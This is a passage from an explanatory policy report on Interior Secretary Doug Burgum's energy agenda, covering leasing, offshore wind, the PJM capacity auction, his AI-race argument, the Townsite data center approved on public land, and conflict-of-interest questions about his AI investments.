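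Congress made a more durable change by passing a permitting law, which a new secretary cannot simply withdraw, unlike Burgum's emergency procedures. In November 2026 the Senate voted 62–33 for the bill, which shortens environmental reviews, limits when opponents can sue and expands federal authority over power lines between states, according to *Senate passes landmark permitting deal* (Portuondo and Cruz, 2026). Trump signed it in early December. *How 4 senators finally cracked permitting reform* (Portuondo and Waldman, 2026) reports that four senators from both parties negotiated the deal over 18 months, and that it nearly failed in September because of a dispute about offshore wind.

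Congress is also responsible for much of the increase in leasing. The tax and spending law of July 2025 required 30 oil and gas lease sales in the Gulf and cut royalty rates. The first of these sales, in December 2025, offered about 80 million acres and drew $300 million in winning bids for 181 blocks. The previous Gulf sale, two years earlier, had raised $382 million despite a higher royalty rate. One sale is weak evidence of demand, but it suggests that access to federal waters was not the industry's main constraint. American oil and gas output was already at a record when Burgum took office, as Richards noted, and new offshore leases usually take years to produce anything.

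In October 2025 Burgum reopened the entire coastal plain of the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska, about 1.56 million acres, to oil and gas leasing. The 2025 law requires four sales there within ten years. The last sale before Burgum took office, held in January 2025, attracted no bids.

The gap between supply and demand is clearer for coal. In September 2025 the department opened 13.1 million acres to coal leasing, and Congress had already lowered the royalty from 12.5 percent to 7. When BLM auctioned 167 million tons in Montana the next month, the only bid was $186,000, or about a tenth of a cent per ton, and the department rejected it. In July 2026 Burgum promoted a government survey that found 356 billion short tons of available coal under federal land outside Alaska. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Releases Major Update on Coal Potential Beneath Federal Lands* (2026)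 described this as enough for at least 600 years. The same survey found only 4.2 billion tons of reserves at active mines, a little over 1 percent of the total.

In July 2026 the department also merged the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leased the seabed, with the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspected offshore rigs. The government had separated these jobs after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill so that officials who raised revenue from drilling would not also police its safety. The merger may well reduce duplicated paperwork, but it brings back that conflict of interest. According to *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026), Matt Giacona, acting director of the Marine Minerals Administration, was preparing in August to leave for Halliburton. That company cemented the Deepwater Horizon well.

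### Baseload and offshore wind

Burgum defends treating wind differently mainly by contrasting baseload plants with wind and solar farms, whose output depends on the weather. Baseload originally meant the minimum amount of electricity that customers use at all hours, and engineers also use the word for plants that run around the clock to meet that demand. Burgum applies it to coal, gas and nuclear plants.

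He also criticizes wind and solar power for not being "dispatchable", which means that operators cannot turn them up whenever they need more power. Dispatchable power is different from baseload power. A nuclear plant usually runs steadily and is slow to adjust, while some gas plants stand idle for most of the year and start only when demand peaks. A battery is dispatchable too, but it has to charge first. Burgum is right that a grid needs enough power on a still winter evening. Each source should be judged by how much it can reliably deliver at the worst moment, and fossil fuel plants can also fail. During a storm in December 2022, nearly a quarter of the generating capacity on the Mid-Atlantic grid was out of action, and most of the failed capacity ran on gas.

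In July 2025 Trump told Interior to find and remove any "preferential treatment" of wind and solar compared with dispatchable sources, according to Alston & Bird's *Executive Order Tracker*. That month the department went well beyond equal treatment and began requiring Burgum's office to review almost every step in approving wind and solar projects on federal land.

On April 16, 2025, Burgum stopped construction of Empire Wind, an 810-megawatt wind project off New York, claiming that the Biden administration had rushed its approval. He let work resume in May after talks with the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, and before any court had ruled. In August the Interior Department stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, when it was about 80 percent complete, but a judge lifted that order a month later. On December 22 the department suspended work on all five large projects then under construction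 off the East Coast, including these two, citing national security risks such as interference with radar. By early February 2026 federal judges had allowed all five to continue, in preliminary rulings that did not settle whether the security concerns were real.

The administration then tried paying developers to leave. In March 2026 it agreed to reimburse the French company TotalEnergies nearly $1 billion that it had spent on two offshore wind leases. In return, TotalEnergies would give up the leases and invest the same amount in American oil and gas. Other developers made similar agreements. This method is safer than a stop order because a company that leaves voluntarily has no reason to sue. But it uses public money to remove potential electricity supply while Burgum is warning of a shortage. Neither offshore wind nor a new gas plant would have produced power immediately, so the policy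 makes sense only if the replacement is substantially cheaper or more reliable, and the payments are not evidence that it is.

### The PJM agreement

The Council's best-documented project is its attempt to get new power plants for PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale markets for more than 67 million people in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which power plants accept payment for promising to be available in a later year. Electricity suppliers pay for this capacity and pass the cost on to customers. Capacity costs rose more than sevenfold over three auctions while the amount purchased fell by nearly 10 percent, according to the Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026). In the December 2025 auction, PJM bought nearly all the capacity offered and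 still fell short of its reliability requirement. Its rules allowed an emergency purchase only after three such shortfalls in a row, according to PJM's *Problem/Opportunity Statement* (2026).

On January 16, 2026, Burgum, Wright and the governors of all 13 states announced a Statement of Principles urging PJM to act sooner. They wanted it to hold an emergency auction by September and offer new plants 15-year contracts, which make it easier for developers to borrow. The cost would fall mainly on companies supplying electricity to new data centers that had neither obtained their own power nor agreed to be cut off during shortages. They also asked PJM to extend a price cap on its regular auctions, speed up its studies of new connections and count proposed data centers in its forecasts only if the developers had committed money. The governors promised to use their influence over state regulators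 to make data centers pay.

The law firm Akin's *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction* (2026) made clear that the statement was not binding. PJM needs FERC's approval to change its market rules. The White House did not invite PJM to the announcement, and a few hours later PJM's board released its own plan for an emergency purchase, after months of deliberation. The idea was therefore not entirely the Council's, but PJM cited the statement as one of its reasons for proceeding, and the pressure probably helped.

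Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had won the price cap by suing PJM and made extending it a condition of taking part, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap*. The Governors of Illinois and New Jersey (2026) welcomed the plan to charge data centers but wrote to PJM that clean power needed protection from federal interference.

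Burgum's department described the result in much stronger terms. The Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) claimed that the Council had "secured an agreement" to advance more than $15 billion in new power projects and that technology companies had committed to funding them. It named none of the companies, and none signed the statement. Burgum promised that the plan would power the region "without charging its citizens a cent". The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) more accurately described the officials as urging PJM to act.

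The price cap was the easiest part to deliver. FERC extended it in April, which Camacho (2026) described in *FERC extends PJM electricity price cap into 2030* as a win for both the White House and the governors. That month the PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) credited the cap with saving customers $13 billion, while Shapiro's office had claimed $18.2 billion. Both figures depend on estimates of what prices would have been without the cap. A cap also weakens the incentive to build new plants, so it made sense to combine it with separate long-term contracts.

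Dividing the cost proved harder. In May PJM's president, Mills (2026), reminded the governors of their promise and warned that other consumers might have to pay if states did not create a way to charge data centers. PJM (2026) announced that the regular auction in July had ended at the price cap, 2.5 percent below the previous price, but had fallen 6,831 megawatts short of the requirement, a gap of between 4 and 5 percent. On July 31 PJM proposed an emergency purchase to fill the gap. According to the American Public Power Association, contracts could last up to 15 years and pay up to $555 per megawatt per day, compared with a cap of about $325 in the regular auctions.

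FERC accepted the proposal on September 29 but suspended it for five months to examine how PJM would allocate costs, how transmission owners could withdraw and how much collateral suppliers would have to provide, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal*. PJM had planned to start taking offers the next day and had to postpone. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, who had attended the January event, was openly annoyed, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026). In October FERC also rejected most of a related plan to cut power to large users that lacked matching new generation. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) reported that FERC found the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory.

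PJM filed a revised proposal on October 29. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026) reports that bidding would open on March 1, 2027, and that PJM would name the winners on May 10. By the time of the filing, utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from data centers and other large users. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might buy as little as 630 megawatts instead of about 6,800. If the original amount would have cost roughly $15 billion, 630 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion. This could still be good for customers, who gain nothing by paying for plants they don't need, and the statement had called for stricter forecasts. But a purchase that small would be far less than the building program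 Burgum announced, and the emergency auction has not yet paid for any new plant.

The Council had meanwhile lost its main specialist on the subject. Peter Lake, a former head of the Texas utility regulator, was its senior director of power and helped develop its proposals for connecting data centers quickly while protecting other customers. He left at the end of July 2026, as PJM was filing its first proposal, with no successor chosen. Burgum praised his "deep real-world expertise" (Siegel and Tamborrino, 2026, *Power grid guru Peter Lake to leave Trump’s Energy Dominance Council*). FERC would probably have objected even if he had stayed, because the division of costs had been in dispute for months.

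### Secrecy and prices

*Trump's Energy Council Is a Massive Sham* (Elder, 2026) charges that the Council operates in secret and has failed to bring down costs. The charge of secrecy has some basis, because Trump's founding order requires the Council to advise the president but does not require public reports. White House bodies that only advise the president generally do not have to release their records under the Freedom of Information Act. The September 2026 order might weaken that protection because the Council now also has disputes to resolve, but a court would have to decide. The officials were more open about the PJM agreement and published the statement they had signed.

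Elder recalls that Trump promised to halve electricity prices and bring gasoline below $2 a gallon. The administration has missed these targets by a wide margin. Gasoline averaged $4.37 in early October 2026, up from a little over $3 when Trump took office. Elder also reports that energy prices have risen by nearly 7 percent since then, but that figure comes from a February article about electricity, so it covers only about the first year. Neither increase proves that the Council made things worse. The war with Iran pushed up the price of oil, and no lease that Burgum had sold could have produced enough in time to offset it.

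Supporters tend to cite the number of actions taken. The American Energy Alliance's *300 Actions the Trump Administration and Congressional Republicans Have Taken* (2026) lists orders, approvals and laws from the first 13 months, and the Council's announcements emphasize agreements and planned investment. Such lists are good evidence of effort, but they do not show whether customers' bills fell. The PJM price cap did give customers some relief, but Shapiro negotiated it in January 2025, before the Council existed.

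## The argument that electricity decides the AI race, and his own stake in it

Burgum wants more coal and gas power largely because he thinks the United States could otherwise lose to China in AI. He has made this case since his confirmation hearing, and it has five steps:

1. AI data centers manufacture intelligence. "We take electricity and an AI data center. We manufacture intelligence," Burgum said in March 2025, as quoted by Groetzinger (2026), in *Data Center Doug wants to “manufacture intelligence” on your public lands*, a critical article from a conservation group.
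2. Whoever makes more intelligence gains economic and military power. In May 2025 he warned that the winner of the AI race "controls the world", according to RealClearWorld's *Burgum Warns Whoever Wins AI Race ‘Controls the World’* (2025).
3. Electricity is the limit. The AI race "is actually an electricity-generation arms race", he said on October 24, 2025, in a talk published as FDD's *Powering U.S. Energy Dominance with Secretary of the Interior Doug Burgum* (2025).
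4. China is adding electricity faster. In the same talk he said China had added 93 gigawatts of coal power in the previous year.
5. The United States therefore needs more baseload power, quickly. "Without baseload we're going to lose the AI arms race to China," he told senators on January 16, 2025, as reported by Brown, McDermott and Dura (2025), in *Trump’s interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more*. In May 2026 he was still saying, "We need a lot more energy" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Boom Will Reshape U.S. Energy Demand, Interior Secretary Says* (2026)).

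Burgum gave his fullest account in the October talk at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. He asked people to stop calling AI facilities data centers. An ordinary data center might process an insurance claim, he said, but an "A.I. factory" makes something that every industry can use, whether to cure cancer or to shoot down missiles. In May 2026 he told North Dakota's oil industry that the state could turn its gas into electricity and then into intelligence, and send the product out by fiber-optic cable. According to *Burgum touts AI data centers, calls Iran war ‘gift to the world’* (Orledge, 2026), he added that nobody had worked out how to protest a cable.

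Burgum considers losing this race a greater threat than climate change. In April 2025 he said the "real existential threat" was a nuclear weapon or defeat in AI, rather than a degree of warming in 2100, according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*. That September, at a gas-industry conference in Italy, he mentioned AI but not nuclear weapons, and called climate change "all solvable". Schonhardt and Hiar (2025), in *Burgum: Losing AI race is more dangerous than climate change*, noted that the world has already warmed by at least 1.2 degrees Celsius, so a single degree understates the problem if Burgum meant total warming. When they asked his department how losing the race would threaten people's existence, a spokesperson called their questions "sensational and ill-informed" and did not explain.

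Burgum has made no readily available statement on loss of control over AI systems, misuse of AI models or how governments should regulate AI.

### What limits AI

The factory comparison is reasonable, but how much useful work a data center gets from each kilowatt-hour depends on its chips and software. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, yet American companies still make the leading AI models, partly because Washington restricts sales of the best chips to China. If electricity alone decided the race, China would be well ahead. Burgum's argument works better as a forecast that once both countries have enough chips, the one that can power them will have an advantage.

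His main military example is also weaker than he suggests. He said Israel had shot down 498 of 500 incoming missiles, but more than 20 Iranian missiles got through in a single attack in October 2024. Missile defense also needs radar and interceptors, which a country cannot produce just by running more data centers.

Electricity is one cause of delay for data centers in the United States, but there are others. Burgum has said that connecting new power to the grid can take seven years. Manufacturers of gas turbines had a yearslong backlog in September 2025, according to Schonhardt and Hiar, so a developer who quickly gets a permit for a gas plant may still have to wait for equipment. In CSIS's *Fireside Chat with Doug Burgum, U.S. Secretary of the Interior* (2026), Burgum put more weight on permits, which he said were holding up more than $1 trillion in spending that companies had already approved.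 That estimate covers projects of all kinds and does not show how much permits delay data centers.

Local opposition is another obstacle to building data centers. Most registered voters oppose a data center in their area, according to a July poll reported by Fortune (2026). NOTUS reported that Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centers, which still needed the governor's signature. More power plants would not remove this opposition, although they might calm fears about electricity bills.

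Demand is also uncertain. Officials warned in 2025 that AI could require the United States to produce 25 percent more electricity within five years, but by late 2026 utilities in the PJM region had cut their demand forecasts.

### Chinese coal, wind and solar

Burgum is right that China is adding electricity much faster than the United States, but his coal figure seems to confuse plants started with plants completed. Global Energy Monitor, a group that tracks power plants, found that China began building 94.5 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2024. Only about 30 gigawatts came into operation that year.

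In the same year China added about 277 gigawatts of solar power and 80 gigawatts of wind. These totals exaggerate the difference from coal, because a gigawatt of solar produces much less energy over a year than a gigawatt of coal. At typical Chinese operating rates, the new wind and solar farms would generate roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year, compared with about 140 for the coal plants completed in 2024. The coal plants that China began building that year would also generate less than the new wind and solar, even if all of them were running.

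China still relies on coal when the wind drops or the sun sets, which supports Burgum's point about reliability. But China's example is a poor argument for restricting renewables. According to Schonhardt and Hiar, China also told new data centers in its national computing hubs to get 80 percent of their electricity from clean sources.

### Wind power and "energy addition"

Many of Burgum's critics agree that AI needs more electricity but object that he has blocked wind farms while warning of a shortage. Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeler at Princeton, told Schonhardt and Hiar that the administration was holding back the fastest-growing and most cost-effective new sources of electricity. Wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80 percent of the generating capacity added in 2024, according to federal figures they cited. Aaron Bartnick, a former Biden official, recommended the policies Burgum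 followed as governor of North Dakota, which gets about 40 percent of its electricity from wind and other renewables.

Neil Chatterjee, a former chairman of FERC, criticized both parties. He said the left had to accept that the country could not win the AI race without fossil fuels, and the right had to accept that fossil fuels alone would not be enough.

Burgum replies that AI needs power after sunset and on still days. He also argues that wind and solar are heavily subsidized and that solar panels and batteries depend on Chinese suppliers. In May 2026 he called the shift away from fossil fuels "energy subtraction" and said the country needed "energy addition". He denied that the administration was ideological and said it favored affordable, reliable and secure power.

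His point about reliability is a good argument against closing gas plants before something can replace them, but a much weaker one against adding a wind farm to a grid that already has gas plants, since the wind farm saves fuel whenever it runs and the gas plants remain available when it doesn't. The concern about Chinese suppliers applies to solar and batteries, but Burgum did not extend it to wind. He also complained that wind, solar and batteries made up 95 percent of the projects waiting for grid connections when Trump took office. Many of those projects would never have been built, but judging by that figure, his policy puts much of the potential new supply at a disadvantage, and blocking that supply is hard to call energy addition.

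In April 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against Interior's restrictions on renewable projects, but the restrictions had already caused significant delays, according to the Revolving Door Project.

### Data centers on public land

Burgum's department has begun to offer land as well as fuel. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which directed the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to authorize data centers on suitable federal land. The order also directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews, partly by using existing exemptions and creating new ones, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The Energy Department acted first and identified 16 sites.

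The Bureau of Land Management approved the first data center on its land on June 26, 2026. The Townsite project would cover 88.5 acres near Boulder City, Nevada, and use up to 167 megawatts. The bureau's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* cited Trump's order and presented the project as an example of "the growing role of public lands" in supporting technology.

The developer, Townsite Solar 2, had had permission since 2023 to build a solar and battery plant there. It first proposed a data center on city land, but Boulder City's planning commission rejected the proposal. The company then turned to the federal site, according to Heatmap's *How the Trump Administration Turned a Solar Farm Into a Data Center*. BLM held no new hearing or comment period, and the city learned of the approval in early July. Boulder City could lose an estimated $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes, and officials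 said it would still have to pay for water and sewer connections and road maintenance.

Federal agencies can sometimes reuse an old environmental review if a new proposal is substantially the same. BLM argued that the data center and the solar plant would occupy the same land, take about as long to build and look similar, since both would be "visually geometric" and less than 30 feet high. This comparison leaves out that the solar plant would generate electricity while the data center would consume it. A data center running constantly at 167 megawatts would use about 1.46 terawatt-hours a year, as much as roughly 140,000 average American homes. Actual use would probably be lower because data centers rarely run at full load all year.

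The solar plant would have had a capacity of 19 megawatts. Groetzinger calculates that the data center would use about nine times the energy the solar plant would have produced, but this compares only their maximum power. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so over a full year the ratio would be closer to 30. The data center would draw on an existing substation and add no generation. If the country is as short of electricity as Burgum believes, replacing a planned power plant with a data center makes the shortage worse.

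Titus (2026), the Democrat who represents the area in Congress, wrote to BLM on July 8 to demand public consultation. Boulder City's council voted unanimously to appeal, and two environmental groups, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club, also appealed. On September 1 the Interior Board of Land Appeals, part of Burgum's department, halted the project while it considered the case. According to Solis's *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (2026), the board found persuasive evidence that BLM had acted "arbitrarily or capriciously" in treating the projects as substantially the same. The Center for Biological Diversity called the order a "tremendous victory" in *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026), though the board had found only that the appeal was likely to succeed.

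ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported in November that the board had sent the project back for further review. The project was still in dispute in December, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026). The developer had planned to begin construction in early 2027 and commercial operation in the second quarter of 2028. A proper review in 2025 or early 2026 might have taken less time than the appeal.

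Burgum has dismissed much of the opposition to data centers. He called worries about water a "red herring", said some of the resistance came from "foreign source dark money", and compared a proposed national moratorium on construction to waving a "surrender flag to China". But in August 2026 he said that Interior should find communities that support data centers, and Boulder City had already shown that it did not support them.

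The US Geological Survey, another part of Interior, published a study of possible data center sites on July 22, 2026. *Colocating artificial intelligence data centers with energy infrastructure on Federal public lands* (Whipple, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) combines a review of the science with a map-based analysis of placing data centers near energy infrastructure. It identifies at least 91.3 million acres, an area almost the size of Montana, that could potentially host them, though each site would still need its own approval. More than a million sites the size of Townsite would fit on that land, so acreage is not what limits AI. By November, BLM was reviewing applications for about 15 data centers in six western states.

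### Investments in AI companies

Burgum's push for data centers could also benefit him financially. Much of his wealth is in funds run by Arthur Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, which has nearly $2 billion under management, according to Twin Cities Business' *Arthur Ventures Just Keeps Growing*. His 2026 disclosure form lists investments in AI companies worth between $18.1 million and $64.4 million, according to Olalde's ProPublica investigation, *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* (2026). The range is wide because officials report each investment's value in broad bands.

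Save Our Parks, a group that campaigns for public lands, decided which holdings counted as AI companies by reading their marketing materials. This method probably counts too many companies, since almost every software firm now advertises AI features. A company that adds an AI assistant to its product might benefit from cheaper computing, but it depends much less on new data centers than a chipmaker or data center developer does. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much Burgum would gain from his own policies.

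Before taking office, Burgum agreed to resign his positions at Arthur Ventures but kept his financial interests there. His ethics agreement acknowledged that his duties as secretary might affect those funds, but Interior had decided that he did not need to sell them "at this time". According to The American Prospect, the agreement did not address his roles on the National Energy Dominance Council and the National Security Council. The Office of Government Ethics certified Burgum's nominee disclosure on January 13, 2025. According to Public Domain, he told senators three days later that he knew of no conflicts of interest, although the question had also covered holdings that might create the appearance of one.

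Burgum has since sold some investments. His transaction report of June 2025 lists a sale of between $1 million and $5 million in Jane Software, held through an Arthur Ventures fund. His sales of stakes in AI companies in 2025 brought capital gains of $2.5 million to $15.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the ProPublica investigation, *Burgum AI Investments and Data Centers on Public Land* (2026). An ethics official who reviewed his *Periodic Transaction Report* of September 2025 concluded that he was complying with the law "on the basis of information contained in this report". The official gave that opinion nine months before the Townsite approval and did not assess Burgum's work on data centers.

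The criminal conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from taking part in a particular matter, such as a permit, that would directly and predictably affect their finances. Ethics specialists told ProPublica that Burgum's investments appeared acceptable under this law, which sets a high burden of proof. Under separate rules, which carry no criminal penalties, officials should avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, said these rules covered Burgum's support for data centers on federal land. Richard Painter, George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, said the Bush administration would have made him step aside from the issue.

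There is a strong case that Burgum appears to have a conflict of interest, because he controls the land, promotes the industry and met representatives of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet more than 20 times between January and November 2025. It is much less clear that his investments drive his policy, because he spent decades in software before he joined the cabinet and already wanted data centers in North Dakota when he was governor.

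Interior said Burgum had met his ethics obligations and called any suggestion that his investments drove his decisions "false and completely unsupported". Burgum said his ethics were "clean as a whistle" (Olalde, 2026, *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*). He said he had invested in software companies before they turned to AI, and that he didn't know the names of all the companies in his portfolio. The timing may show that he didn't buy them to profit from his office, but he can still profit from them now. He also signs disclosure forms that name companies in his funds, so not knowing the names is a weaker defense than it would be if he had put his money in a blind trust, in which an independent manager invests without telling the owner.

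Democrats in Congress were pressing Burgum before ProPublica published its findings. In September 2026 Representative Jared Huffman accused Trump of "selling out America’s public lands to the richest corporations", as quoted by Walker (2026) in *Democrats Demand Answers on Trump Plan to Build Data Centers*. In October several Democratic senators told Burgum to stop all efforts to develop data centers on public land. By mid-November a dozen Democrats were seeking limits, a ban or an investigation into whether administration officials stood to profit. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada was drafting a bill to regulate data centers on public land and planned to use the powers of the committee that oversees Interior, on which she sits, to press for more openness.
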